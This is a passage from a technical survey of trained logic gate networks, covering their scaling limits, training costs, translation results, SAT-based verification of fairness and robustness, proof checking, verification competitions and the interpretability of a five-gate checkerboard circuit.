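| 251,000 | 99.38% | 62 | *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* |
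| 1,270,000 | 99.35% | 65 | Petersen and colleagues |

Going from 4,000 to 8,000 gates removes 49 errors, while going from 32,000 to 251,000 removes 43, so each gate added at the larger sizes reduces errors very little. Someone who wants a circuit that a person might read could reasonably choose the smallest one and accept the extra errors.

This trade-off is much worse on harder images. On CIFAR-10, Fojcik and colleagues' circuits scored 55.11% with 8,000 gates and 60.98% with 256,000, and no small circuit comes close to 86%, so the small circuits an auditor would want are available mainly for easy tasks.

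### What blocks larger networks

Ordinary networks usually improve when developers make them larger. Gate networks have done so much less reliably, for several reasons.

One is that two-input gates limit how much of the input each output can depend on. Brändle, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *From MNIST to ImageNet*, trained gate networks on ImageNet-32, which contains photographs in up to 1,000 classes, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. Each image was encoded as 9,216 bits. Their network had six layers of 256,000 gates, so each gate in the last layer could depend on at most $2^6 = 64$ of those bits, or 0.7% of the image. They compared it with an ordinary network that had three layers of 512 neurons and no convolution, in which every output could depend on the whole image.

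The gate network came close to the ordinary one with up to 100 classes but fell behind with more. Doubling the width of its layers made no significant difference. Gate networks outperformed the ordinary network with 2,000 classes on an artificial dataset where a few fixed bits identify each class, so the number of classes does not seem to be the main problem. Real photographs vary much more within a class, and 64 bits are probably too few to recognize them. The experiment on photographs is the closest to an ImageNet result for gate networks, but it used tiny images and a weak baseline. Brändle and colleagues did not try larger images because the networks take so long to train.

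Adding layers often makes randomly wired networks less accurate, even though it should let each output depend on more of the input. In *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks*, An, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 12,000 gates per layer on CIFAR-10, using straight-through training and gates initialized to copy an input. Accuracy still fell from 50.56% with four layers to 47.91% with 150.

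They blame the wiring. In a deep random network, nearly every early gate feeds into nearly every output through some path. When the training program works out how an early gate should change, the signals from different outputs either fade away or cancel out. An and colleagues therefore give each output its own chain of gates. Gate $i$ in layer $\ell$ takes one input from the gate directly below it and the other straight from the image:

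$$h_\ell^i = g_\ell^i\big(h_{\ell-1}^i,\; x^{b}\big).$$

Here $h$ is a gate's output, $g$ is its operation and $x^b$ is one bit of the image. With this wiring, accuracy rose from 53.59% with four layers to 56.50% with 150, but the 150-layer network has 1.8 million gates. A four-layer version with 128,000 gates per layer reached 57.31% with 512,000 gates in total.

The chains may be more useful to an auditor than to a developer. Each layer adds at most one new image bit to a chain, so an output of a 100-layer network depends on at most 101 bits. In one trained circuit of that depth, 88.4% of the gates copied the value from the layer below, and 11.4% combined it with an image bit. That is about eleven combining steps per chain, which a person could read as a short list of rules. But there are 12,000 chains, and none can use a result computed in another.

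Widening a convolutional network adds kernels, the small trees of gates meant to detect patterns, but many of the added kernels are close to copies of existing ones. In *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the gates in matching positions for each pair of trees in a layer and counted the truth-table rows on which the gates disagreed. The average difference fell from 3.05 rows to 1.86 as the base width grew from 128 kernels to 512.

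Their remedy is to divide the gates into groups and add a router, a small circuit of gates that picks one group for each input. Most of the duplication was in the first gates of each tree, so the final version switches only those. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 68.56% to 70.28%. A router with random, untrained settings reached 69.35%, so almost half the gain did not depend on learning where to send each image. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, accuracy rose from 10.55% to 13.35%, but extra depth did not help.

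Routing also complicates the audit, because different gates matter for different inputs. An auditor has to understand what each group of gates does and what makes the router switch between groups. A rare condition that sends an input to an unusual group would be an obvious place to look for a hidden trigger.

### Time and memory in training

The original training method is slow and needs a lot of memory because it uses 16 numbers and 16 formulas for every gate. Learned wiring adds many more numbers. With two layers of 128,000 gates, letting each input in the second layer connect to any gate in the first would require storing $2 \times 128{,}000^2$, or about 33 billion, connection strengths. Fojcik and colleagues limited each input to 32 candidates, which reduces that layer's total to about 8 million.

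They also found a shortcut for the gates. All 16 relaxed formulas are combinations of the same four terms, so a node's output can always be written as

$$c_1 + c_2\,a + c_3\,b + c_4\,ab.$$

The program calculates the four coefficients from the node's 16 probabilities and skips the separate formulas. For three layers of 32,000 gates on MNIST, this cut training time from 31.6 minutes to 8.0. Storing only four numbers per gate, instead of 16, also saves memory. Rüttgers and colleagues report that it made the gradient calculation up to 1.86 times as fast and cut the number of training steps by a factor of 8.5.

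The most demanding part of training the convolutional networks is storing every gate's output from the forward pass, because the gradient depends on those outputs. Petersen and colleagues stored only each tree's final output and recalculated the rest when needed, which reduced memory use by 90%.

With these savings, Fojcik and colleagues trained their 8,000-gate MNIST circuit in 4.3 minutes and reached 60.98% on CIFAR-10 in 1.8 hours. In 2022, a similar CIFAR-10 score took 24.2 hours, although on an older processor. Slow training is no longer much of an obstacle for small circuits, but Fojcik and colleagues still describe learned wiring as hard to scale to large ones.

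### Learning from an ordinary network

If ordinary networks are easier to train, a gate network might learn from one. In distillation, a trained network (the teacher) helps to train another (the student). A label says only that a patient has a disease, whereas the teacher might give it a probability of 70%, which tells the student that this is a borderline case. Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, applied this to gate networks with learned wiring. Their loss combines the two kinds of information:

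$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}(p^{t} \,\|\, p^{s}) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathrm{CE}(\hat{p}, y).$$

The KL term measures how far the student's probabilities $p^s$ are from the teacher's $p^t$, after a temperature $T$ has made both less extreme. The CE term is the usual loss, which compares the student's ordinary predictions $\hat{p}$ with the true label $y$. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

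Suh and Jha tested four variants of distillation on 20 tabular datasets, mostly medical and financial. They report improvements of up to 15 percentage points, the largest on a liver disease dataset. But they picked the best variant for each dataset after seeing the test scores, which makes distillation look better than it is. Each variant on its own beat training without a teacher on only 9 to 11 of the 20 datasets. Averaged over all 20, the teachers scored 85.5%, gate networks trained without a teacher scored 76.9%, and the four variants scored between 76.4% and 77.9%, so distillation closed little of the gap.

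Training with a teacher may save time. On a larger income dataset, the usual search for good training settings took about 13 hours and gave 82.64%. With a teacher, Suh and Jha skipped most of the search and got 82.60% in about three hours. They do not report a run that skipped the search and had no teacher, so it is unclear how much the teacher contributed.

Even if distillation succeeded, an auditor could not check the teacher by checking the student, because the student only imitates the teacher and gives noticeably worse answers on most of these datasets.

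### Translation

Language is a much harder test than small images or tables. In *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Bührer, Plesner and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent gate network on WMT 2014, a standard collection that includes 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs. One part of the network reads the English words in turn and stores a summary as bits, which another part uses to produce the German words one at a time. They limited sentences to 16 words and used a shared vocabulary of 16,000 words.

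The table gives each network's BLEU score, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation overlaps with a human one, and the share of words it predicted correctly. The closest comparison is the GRU, an ordinary recurrent network. (The G stands for "gated", but its gates are real-valued and have nothing to do with logic gates.)

| Network | BLEU | Words correct |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 5.98 | 35.3% |
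| GRU | 5.41 | 34.2% |
| Gate network before hardening | 5.00 | 30.9% |
| Simple recurrent network | 4.59 | 29.6% |
| Gate network after hardening | 4.39 | 27.7% |

Before hardening, the gate network was 0.41 points behind the GRU. After hardening, it was 1.02 points behind and had dropped below the simple recurrent network. All of these scores are very low. The original transformer, the design behind today's language models, scored 28.4 on this benchmark in 2017, though without the 16-word limit.

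Poor memory does not seem to be the reason. Gates copy bits well, and in a separate test where the networks had to repeat the word they had seen 12 positions earlier, the gate network was correct 64.6% of the time, compared with 28.1% for the GRU and 2.1% for the simple recurrent network.

The gate network did worse on text in the form that language models use. In short trial runs, it predicted 23.28% of words correctly with its normal settings. This fell to 11.08% when Bührer and colleagues split the words into smaller pieces, as most language models do. With a limit of 64 words instead of 16, it averaged 7.56%, and results varied very widely between runs. Current language models read many thousands of words at once.

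Language models use attention, which lets them draw on whichever earlier words matter most for predicting the next one. Nobody appears to have published a language model whose attention is built from trained logic gates. A gate network's wiring is fixed once training ends, so the circuit would need many extra gates to switch between the earlier words it might draw on.

The difference in size is also enormous. Suh and Jha's counts imply about 620 gates for each arithmetic operation on 16-bit numbers. A language model with a billion weights, which is small by current standards, performs roughly a billion multiplications for each word. Converting those multiplications directly into gates would take more than 600 billion gates, about ten thousand times as many as in the 61-million-gate image network. A circuit trained from scratch might need far fewer, but nobody has trained one that could show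 this.

### Cheap to run, expensive to train

The finished circuits are fast because a chip can run all the gates in a layer at once and needs no multiplications. Petersen and colleagues' 16-million-gate network classified a CIFAR-10 image in 24 nanoseconds on an FPGA. An earlier binarized network with about the same accuracy took 45.6 microseconds, 1,900 times as long.

Energy use is low too. Fieldhouse and Tang designed a chip for an MNIST circuit. In simulation, it classified 41.8 million images a second at 97% accuracy while drawing 83.88 milliwatts, or 2.0 nanojoules per image. The commercial chip uses about 1.1 microjoules per image, some 550 times as much, but is 99.6% accurate. Fieldhouse and Tang also added a term to the loss that favors gates that take up less chip area. It reduced the area of a larger MNIST circuit by 35% and lowered its accuracy from 98.04% to 97.66%.

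Low running costs can pay for expensive training if people use the model enough. If training costs $C$ and each use costs $c$, then $n$ uses cost $C + nc$ in total, and a gate network becomes cheaper than a dense one once

$$n > \frac{C_{\text{gate}} - C_{\text{dense}}}{c_{\text{dense}} - c_{\text{gate}}}.$$

A sensor that classifies images all day would soon pass this point. The companies that build the most capable language models would spread the training over even more uses, so the formula might seem to favor gates for them too.

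But the formula assumes that both models do the same job, and no gate network can do the job of a current language model. Training cost also matters because a developer with a fixed amount of computing power has to train a weaker model if the method needs several times as much for the same result. A company competing on capability would lose more from that than it gained from cheaper answers. Nobody knows how much extra computing power a language model would need. In 2022, training a gate network to match the ordinary network took 13 times as long as training the ordinary network on MNIST, but only 1.6 times as long on CIFAR-10, where the ordinary network was weak.

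The hardware savings may not carry over to large models either. Gate networks run fastest when the whole circuit is laid out on a chip, which becomes difficult at sizes far smaller than a language model. Fojcik and colleagues could not fit one of their circuits, which used 128,000 gates to recognize clothes, on their FPGA. Petersen and colleagues stopped their hardware tests on CIFAR-10 at 16 million gates because of the labor involved. Park and colleagues, who work on making gate networks larger, acknowledge that these networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones and that reaching the scale of large language models remains a challenge. For now, developers building small devices for narrow tasks have the most reason to choose a gate network.

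## Proving properties of a trained gate network

The gate networks that people can train today are small, which helps with verification because a program has to translate the whole circuit into a formula before a SAT solver can look for violations of a rule.

### From circuit to formula

SAT solvers accept formulas in a standard form, a list of clauses. Each clause joins a few variables with OR, and some may be negated. An assignment of 0s and 1s satisfies the formula if it makes every clause true.

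To translate a circuit, the program gives each wire its own variable. It then writes a few clauses for each gate, chosen so that only the rows of the gate's truth table satisfy them. For $g = a \text{ AND } b$, three clauses are enough:

$$(\neg g \lor a), \qquad (\neg g \lor b), \qquad (g \lor \neg a \lor \neg b).$$

Here $\neg$ means NOT and $\lor$ means OR. The first two clauses stop $g$ from being 1 when either input is 0, and the third forces $g$ to be 1 when both inputs are 1. XOR takes four clauses, the most any two-input gate needs, so a network of 900 gates becomes at most 3,600 clauses.

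This translation is called Tseitin's transformation. The number of clauses grows only in proportion to the number of gates, a general result that Goyal and Dutta (2026) use in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*. The variables for internal wires make this possible. Without them, the program would have to write the output in terms of the inputs alone, repeating a gate's whole expression wherever another gate uses it. In a circuit 20 layers deep, the expression for one output could then contain input bits about a million times.

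### A proof about three gates

Suppose a tiny network decides whether to grant a loan. Input $a$ is 1 if the applicant repaid their last loan, and input $b$ is a sensitive attribute such as gender. Training has produced this circuit:

$$y = (a \text{ AND } b) \text{ OR } (a \text{ AND NOT } b).$$

Two of the three gates read $b$, so somebody looking at the wiring might suspect discrimination. To find out whether $b$ can affect the decision, call the outputs of the first two gates $p$ and $q$ and write out the clauses:

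| Gate | Clauses |
|---|---|
| $p = a$ AND $b$ | $(\neg p \lor a)$, $(\neg p \lor b)$, $(p \lor \neg a \lor \neg b)$ |
| $q = a$ AND NOT $b$ | $(\neg q \lor a)$, $(\neg q \lor \neg b)$, $(q \lor \neg a \lor b)$ |
| $y = p$ OR $q$ | $(y \lor \neg p)$, $(y \lor \neg q)$, $(\neg y \lor p \lor q)$ |

The next step adds a second copy of the circuit for a second applicant, with variables $b'$, $p'$, $q'$ and $y'$. Both copies use the same $a$. Two clauses, $(b \lor b')$ and $(\neg b \lor \neg b')$, make the applicants differ in the sensitive attribute, and another two, $(y \lor y')$ and $(\neg y \lor \neg y')$, make their outcomes differ. The full formula has 22 clauses over nine variables. Any assignment that satisfies them all describes two applicants who differ only in $b$ and get different outcomes.

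The solver guesses a value for one variable and follows the consequences. Whenever all but one of the terms in a clause are false, the remaining term has to be true. Here the search is short:

1. Guess $a = 0$. Then $p$ and $q$ must be 0, so $y$ is 0. The same reasoning makes $y'$ 0, which breaks the clause $(y \lor y')$. The solver records that $a$ must be 1.
2. Guess $b = 1$. Then $p$ is 1, so $y$ is 1. The other applicant has $b' = 0$, which makes $q'$ and therefore $y'$ equal to 1. This breaks $(\neg y \lor \neg y')$, so $b$ must be 0.
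3. With $b = 0$, $q$ and $y$ are 1. The other applicant has $b' = 1$, so $p'$ and $y'$ are 1 as well, and the same clause breaks again.

No possibilities remain, so the formula has no solution and $b$ never affects the decision. If training had made the second gate NOT $b$, the solver would have found a counterexample in which $a = 0$ and the applicant with $b = 1$ gets a 0 while the applicant with $b = 0$ gets a 1.

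A person could check this circuit by trying all four combinations of $a$ and $b$. That stops being possible at around 100 input bits, which have more than $10^{30}$ combinations. The translation works the same way at any size, but the search may not finish.

### Fairness and robustness for every pair of inputs

Kresse and colleagues applied this method to trained gate networks, checking their confidence rule, with its threshold $\kappa$, for both fairness and robustness. The fairness check compares two people who differ only in the sensitive attribute. The robustness check compares two inputs whose categories all match but whose numerical features may each differ by up to $\epsilon$ steps of the thermometer encoding. Both properties are global, meaning that they cover every such pair of possible inputs. Much other work on verification concerns only local robustness, which is whether small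 changes to one particular input can change the answer.

The networks had three layers of 50, 100, 150, 200, 250 or 300 gates. Kresse and colleagues trained five networks of each size on each of five tabular datasets:

| Dataset | People | Features (numerical) | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 16 (4) | 2 |
| Law School | 21,982 | 9 (4) | 2 |
| Adult (income) | 46,033 | 7 (3) | 2 |
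| COMPAS (criminal justice) | 60,798 | 8 (1) | 3 |
| Adult, five income brackets | 195,665 | 7 (3) | 5 |

For each network, they looked for the lowest threshold $\kappa$ at which no counterexample exists. They ran the SAT solver Kissat at one value of $\kappa$, raised or lowered $\kappa$ depending on the result, and repeated this until they had narrowed the threshold to within 0.05. The time limit was eight hours.

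The solver could check fairness with respect to gender and ethnicity for every network trained on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, German Credit, it could check the networks with up to 100 gates per layer but ran out of time on most of the larger ones. When the sensitive attribute was gender, it finished checking only one of those 20 larger networks, which had 150 gates per layer. German Credit has the fewest people of the five datasets but the most features. Kresse and colleagues suspect that the size of the input encoding, especially the number of numerical features, slows the solver down.

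A successful run here means that the solver found a confidence level above which equal treatment is guaranteed. If that level is 0.8, two people who differ only in ethnicity might still get different predictions when the network is less than 80% confident. One small German Credit network did better, because changing the applicant's age could not change its prediction at any confidence level.

A threshold can also be so high that no valid input reaches it, which makes the guarantee empty. Kresse and colleagues therefore used the solver to check for this. For fairness, at least one valid input always reached the threshold. For robustness on the Adult data, with numerical features allowed to differ by four or five steps, none did. An auditor told only that this property was "verified" would not know that the guarantee applied to no inputs.

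### Why the last layer slows the solver

Most of a gate network translates easily into clauses, but its last step counts the 1s in each class's block of outputs, which is awkward to express in clauses. Kresse and colleagues count with a sorting network, a circuit that rearranges bits so that all the 1s come first. The tenth sorted bit is then 1 exactly when at least ten of the original bits were 1, so the formula can compare the classes position by position. The circuit consists of comparators, each of which puts two bits in order using an OR gate for the larger bit and an AND gate for the smaller.

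These circuits are bigger than the networks whose outputs they count. A standard design by Ken Batcher needs 3,839 comparators, or 7,678 gates, to sort 256 bits, while a trained network with three layers of 256 gates has only 768. The formula also contains two copies of the network and has to sort the outputs of both.

Kresse and colleagues found on the Adult data that solving time rose substantially when they enlarged the last layer and kept the others at 150 gates, but only a little when they kept the last layer at 150 and enlarged the others. They point out that a bigger last layer also makes confidence more fine-grained. With 300 output gates and two classes, each class has 150 gates, so the highest confidence short of certainty is 150/151, or about 0.99. The solver then has to rule out violations at many closely spaced confidence levels. Networks with more classes were generally faster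 to verify, possibly because each class has fewer gates to count.

A developer who expects an audit could therefore keep the last layer small and put extra gates earlier in the network. This reduces accuracy somewhat. The largest Adult networks scored 82.6% with 150 output gates, against 83.4% when the last layer grew to 300 instead.

### Is it faster than verifying ordinary networks?

Kresse and colleagues did not publish a timing comparison with verifiers for ordinary networks because they got different times when they reran the closest earlier work. In that work, Athavale and colleagues (2024) checked similar properties of ordinary networks with an SMT solver, which is a SAT solver extended to handle arithmetic, and reported that most checks took under a minute. Some took several minutes when Kresse and colleagues reran them, and correspondence between the two groups did not resolve the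 difference. Kresse and colleagues report that even their smallest networks were about as accurate as Athavale's or more so, except on COMPAS, where the networks needed more than 100 gates per layer to reach that accuracy.

*Truth Table Net* (2024), by Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues, does report a large speed advantage for networks built from small filters. During training, each filter is a small neural network with real-valued weights but binary inputs and output. A filter with nine input bits has only 512 possible inputs, so after training a computer can try them all and replace the filter with its truth table. The table matches the trained filter exactly, so this step creates no discretization gap. Another program then turns each table into clauses.

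Benamira and colleagues verified the local robustness of truth-table networks on images, checking whether the predicted class stays the same when every pixel may change by a small amount. In the abstract, they report about 10 milliseconds per check, against about 100 seconds for ordinary networks. The detailed averages are 0.06 seconds against 96 on MNIST and 0.14 against 175 on CIFAR-10. The baseline was α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, running on ordinary networks from an annual verification competition. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 13% of the MNIST checks and 27% of the CIFAR-10 checks, while the truth-table networks had no timeouts.

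Benamira and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of results are not directly comparable, because the verifiers worked on different networks. The truth-table networks were also much less accurate than ordinary ones can be. The useful measure here is verified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and can be proven to still classify correctly after any allowed change. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for ordinary networks trained to be robust. The table lists them with figures for the truth-table networks and the binarized networks that Benamira and colleagues used for comparison. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255, and all the images are from CIFAR-10.

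| Network | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-table | 2 | 49.23% | 32.32% |
| Binarized | 2 | 47.35% | 30.49% |
| Ordinary | 2 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| Truth-table | 8 | 31.13% | 21.08% |
| Binarized | 8 | 35.00% | 22.55% |
| Ordinary | 8 | 57.19% | 35.49% |

The ordinary networks have about twice the verified accuracy of the discrete ones at the smaller change and over one and a half times as much at the larger. They took far more computation to verify, and the solver still hit a 1,000-second limit on 6.58% and 1.34% of the images. They are also two years newer, so some of the gap reflects progress in training. Still, ordinary networks are currently the better choice for an auditor who wants as many provably safe answers as possible and can wait longer for the proofs. Discrete networks make more sense when an auditor has to run many checks,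 for instance after every model update.

### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it. A solver's finding that no counterexample exists is harder to trust, because a bug could have made the solver skip part of the search. SAT researchers therefore have the solver write out a proof, which a separate and much simpler program checks.

The proof is a list of new clauses, each of which follows from the clauses before it, and it ends in a contradiction. For the three-gate circuit, it has three lines: "$a$ is 1", "$b$ is 0" and the contradiction. To check the first line, the checker assumes the opposite ($a = 0$), follows the consequences and confirms that a clause becomes false. The checker does not have to guess or search, so its code can be short enough for people to prove correct.

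Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built such a system for binarized networks, and they proved their checker correct down to its machine code. Their main difficulty was again counting. A binarized neuron outputs 1 when at least $k$ of its incoming signals match its weights:

$$y \leftrightarrow (l_1 + l_2 + \dots + l_n \geq k).$$

Translating these counts can produce millions of clauses, even for a network of a few hundred neurons. Yang and colleagues instead extended the solver and the checker to handle them directly.

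The test set had 960 robustness questions. The network was robust in 125 of them, so those had a proof to find. With 500 seconds per question, the system produced and checked proofs for 124. A leading solver that used only clauses did so for 77. Another solver, which handles sums directly, solved 123, but its checker could confirm only 67 of the proofs in time. Building the system's checker also exposed a bug that ordinary testing would probably have missed. The system's solver had been drawing false conclusions from some neurons.

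The other 835 questions had counterexamples. An auditor might want to know how many there are, since one failure in a trillion inputs is less worrying than one in ten. Yang and colleagues estimate the number by adding random XOR conditions to the formula, each of which removes about half of the remaining counterexamples. If five are left after 30 conditions, there were originally about $5 \times 2^{30}$, or five billion. With their settings, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true number with at least 80% probability. They obtained certified estimates for 86% of the questions, compared with 4% for the earlier method.

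These experiments used binarized networks, but the tools accept any formula made of clauses and counts. A gate network consists of gates followed by counts, so an auditor could use the tools on it too. They might also help with the slow last layer, since they would not need a sorting network to compare a class's count with a fixed number.

Verifiers for ordinary networks are behind in this respect. Yang and colleagues know of no fully verified proof checker for them, and Ladner and colleagues list compulsory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Proofs are needed because verifiers can give wrong answers. In the 2026 competition, the fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that the organizers scored as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one and the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, gave none. Two researchers built Vibecheck in two months, mostly by having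 a language model write the code, so a user might particularly want a proof that does not depend on that code.

### What verifiers can now do with ordinary networks

The competition's results show that ease of verification is still far from a decisive argument for gate networks. The main part of the competition grew from 16 sets of problems in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 24 in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems by either proving the property or finding a counterexample. The table gives its results on six of the sets.

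| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Rules about which turn to advise | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Database and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | Limited error; a larger input gives a larger output | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety of simple controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | The system stays within safe limits from any state | 6 | 6 | 0 |
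| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | Small pixel changes do not change the class | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Binarized traffic-sign classifiers | 905,000 to 1.8 million | Same | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The 18 proofs about VGG16 each cover only one image and small changes to it, which makes the problem much easier, so comparing VGG16's 138 million parameters with 900 gates does not settle the matter. Verifiers of this kind first calculate the lowest and highest value each neuron can take over the allowed inputs. If a neuron's sum is always positive or always negative in that range, the verifier can treat the neuron as simple arithmetic instead of considering two cases. Close to a single image, this can be true of most neurons. Over all possible inputs, far more neurons could have sums of either sign, and the number of cases grows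 very rapidly.

The simple controllers are a fairer comparison for Kresse's global properties, because their properties must hold from every state the system can be in. These networks are also small, with at most about 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Properties that compare two inputs are no longer specific to discrete networks. Some of the properties tested on the database networks are of this kind, and in a separate part of the competition, the winner settled all 50 problems that relate two collision-avoidance networks to each other.

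The general tools struggle with the networks in the last two rows. Transformers are hard to verify even at 76,000 parameters. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. However, the designers of that set had already removed most images with counterexamples, so it would rarely reveal false proofs, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. No tool proved anything about the traffic-sign networks, whose binary weights did not make them easy for verifiers designed around real numbers.

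None of the competition's problems involved a logic gate network, so its results don't directly measure how gate networks would compare on equal terms.

### Discrete networks can still be hard to verify

A solver may take too long to finish even when the network is made of gates. Deciding whether some input makes a circuit output 1 is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds solutions quickly in every case, and most researchers doubt that one exists. Any circuit can be a gate network, so a verifier that was fast on all gate networks would solve every NP-complete problem quickly.

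Ordinary networks inherit the difficulty because they can imitate gates. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes how to build any logical formula into one. The main obstacle is to stop the inputs from taking values between 0 and 1, and for this the construction uses the quantity

$$x - \max(0,\, 2x - 1).$$

A function that is 0 when $x$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between can turn a real-valued input into a bit, if a rule requires the function to be 0. The competition includes 100 networks made this way, from formulas with up to 100 variables. Four tools settled all 100. These problems are hard only in the worst case, so a particular formula may be easy.

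The number of gates in a trained network is a poor guide to how long a proof will take. Many of Kresse's networks took little time to check, and every check of one COMPAS network with 900 gates took less than ten seconds. On German Credit, however, the checks for most of the networks with 450 gates did not finish within eight hours.

The difficulty of a proof can depend as much on the property as on the network, so an auditor who can accept a narrower guarantee may need far less computation. Goyal and Dutta studied binarized classifiers that see an image with a rectangular patch covered up. If each covered pixel may take any value, deciding whether some covering changes the predicted class is NP-complete. If the whole patch has a single color $c$, the problem becomes easy. Each neuron in the first layer then receives a sum of the form $mc + r$, where $m$ and $r$ are fixed numbers, so it can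 switch at most at one value of $c$. With 500 neurons in that layer, there are at most 500 switching points and 501 ranges of color between them. Within a range, no neuron's output changes, so an auditor only has to test one color from each range at each position of the patch.

### Exact answers

Discrete values do remove the problem of rounding. Computers store real numbers to a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In standard floating-point arithmetic, $(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)$ gives 0.6. Many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, but the network runs on rounded ones, and two chips may round differently. A proof about the exact network may therefore not hold for the one in use. Benamira and colleagues cite work by Jia and Rinard on exploiting such errors to attack networks that had passed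 verification.

The competition's organizers face this problem too. They used to accept counterexamples that broke the rules by a tiny margin, so one tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 they required each counterexample's input to obey the limits exactly, and they ran every network with one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases can still depend on numerical details.

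An AND gate gives the same output for the same inputs on every chip, so a proof about a gate network applies to every correct copy of it. The proof doesn't cover the step that encodes the data as bits, so the auditor has to check that separately.

A formula can also express a gate network's confidence exactly, because that confidence is a ratio of two counts. An ordinary classifier usually calculates confidence with softmax, which uses exponentials. SMT solvers cannot handle exponentials directly, so Athavale and colleagues approximated softmax. The approximation can produce false counterexamples, which are pairs of inputs that break the rule in the approximate network but not in the real one, and its errors grow with the number of classes. Because gate networks do not need this approximation, Kresse and colleagues could verify a task with five classes.

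### Why nobody can verify honesty

All the properties so far relate inputs to outputs, such as requiring a particular turn at a given position or the same class for similar people. The variables in a formula stand for the network's wires, so a specification can only be written in terms of the values on those wires or values calculated from them. Honesty does not fit this form because it depends on whether the model's statements match what the model takes to be true, and no known wire or combination of wires in a language model represents what the model takes to be true.

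An auditor could try to prove that a model is honest in a few ways, but each has a problem. The auditor could require every answer to be correct, but then the specification would have to contain the correct answer to every question. Correctness is also a different property from honesty, since an honest model can be mistaken. Checking the model against correct answers to a fixed list of questions is possible, but that is only testing. Or the auditor could look for the bits that encode the model's beliefs and require its answers to agree with them. That might work if such bits exist, but someone would first have to identify them by inspection, and the proof would be no more reliable than that identification.

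The closest thing to an honesty property in the 2026 competition concerns chatbots having to admit they are not human, which Ladner and colleagues note recent EU legislation requires. The network tested is a small classifier, with about 4,000 parameters, that recognizes when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. Its designers took many such questions, reworded each in several ways, and used a language model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers. For each question, they drew the smallest box around all its versions, and the verifier had to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The problem set also includes a classifier for requests for medical advice. Of the 1,080 boxes for the two classifiers, the winning tool proved the classifier correct throughout 418 and found counterexamples in the other 662.

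Even a perfect score would prove very little about the chatbot's honesty, because the classifier only detects the question and the specification does not cover the chatbot's answer. A new wording of the question could fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it might not correspond to any sentence a person could write. The designers did well to turn a legal duty into something a computer can check, but they had to replace the duty with a much narrower one.

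Verification can be more useful when a person supplies a claim about how the network works. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for ordinary networks. Its method takes the small part of a network that supposedly explains a behavior and joins it to the full network. A verifier then tries to prove that the two give nearly the same score to the correct class $k$ for every input $z$ in some region:

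$$|C_k(z) - G_k(z)| \leq \delta,$$

where $C$ is the small part, $G$ is the full network and $\delta$ is the allowed difference.

For a gate network, the allowed difference can be zero. Someone studying the loan circuit might notice that $y$ always copies $a$. To test this, they would add a clause or two requiring $y$ and $a$ to differ, then run the solver, which would find no solution. They could then replace three gates with a single wire, knowing that the output would stay the same for every input. The solver could check such a claim on a larger circuit in the same way, but a person or another program would first have to propose it.

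## Whether people can understand a learned circuit

Someone has to understand at least part of the circuit to propose a claim for a solver to check. The best case so far is a circuit that uses five gates to draw a checkerboard.

### Five gates and a checkerboard

The circuit comes from *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, in which Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues at Google (2025) trained gate networks to draw pictures. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all follow the same rule. At each step, the rule computes a cell's new state from its current state and those of its eight neighbors. Here the rule is a trained circuit. For the checkerboard, each cell stores eight bits, one for its pixel's color and seven for memory. The 16 × 16 grid starts with random bits and should show a checkerboard of 2 × 2 squares after 20 steps. The loss compares only the final picture with the target,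 so training can settle on any way of producing it.

The part of the network that computes a cell's new state started with 2,816 gates. After training, only 22 gates in the whole circuit did anything except copy an input, and some of those had no path to the output. Removing them left six gates, one of which, an AND gate, was redundant.

Five two-input gates have ten inputs in total, so a cell's next state depends on at most ten bits that the gates read, plus any bits it copies. A table with 1,024 rows covers every case. A person could write it out in about a day, and it would fully explain the rule.

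The table describes one cell for one step, though, while the picture comes from 256 cells over 20 steps. Even with a single random bit per cell, there would be $2^{256}$ possible starting grids. Miotti and colleagues learned the most interesting facts about the circuit by running it. The pattern spreads from the bottom left to the top right, although nothing in the design favors a direction. The circuit also works on a 64 × 64 grid when run for four times as many steps, and it repairs the picture after a block of cells has temporarily stopped working. Somebody could perhaps derive all this from the five gates, but inspecting each gate separately doesn't reveal it.

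The other automata in the paper are larger. The table gives the gates that do more than copy an input.

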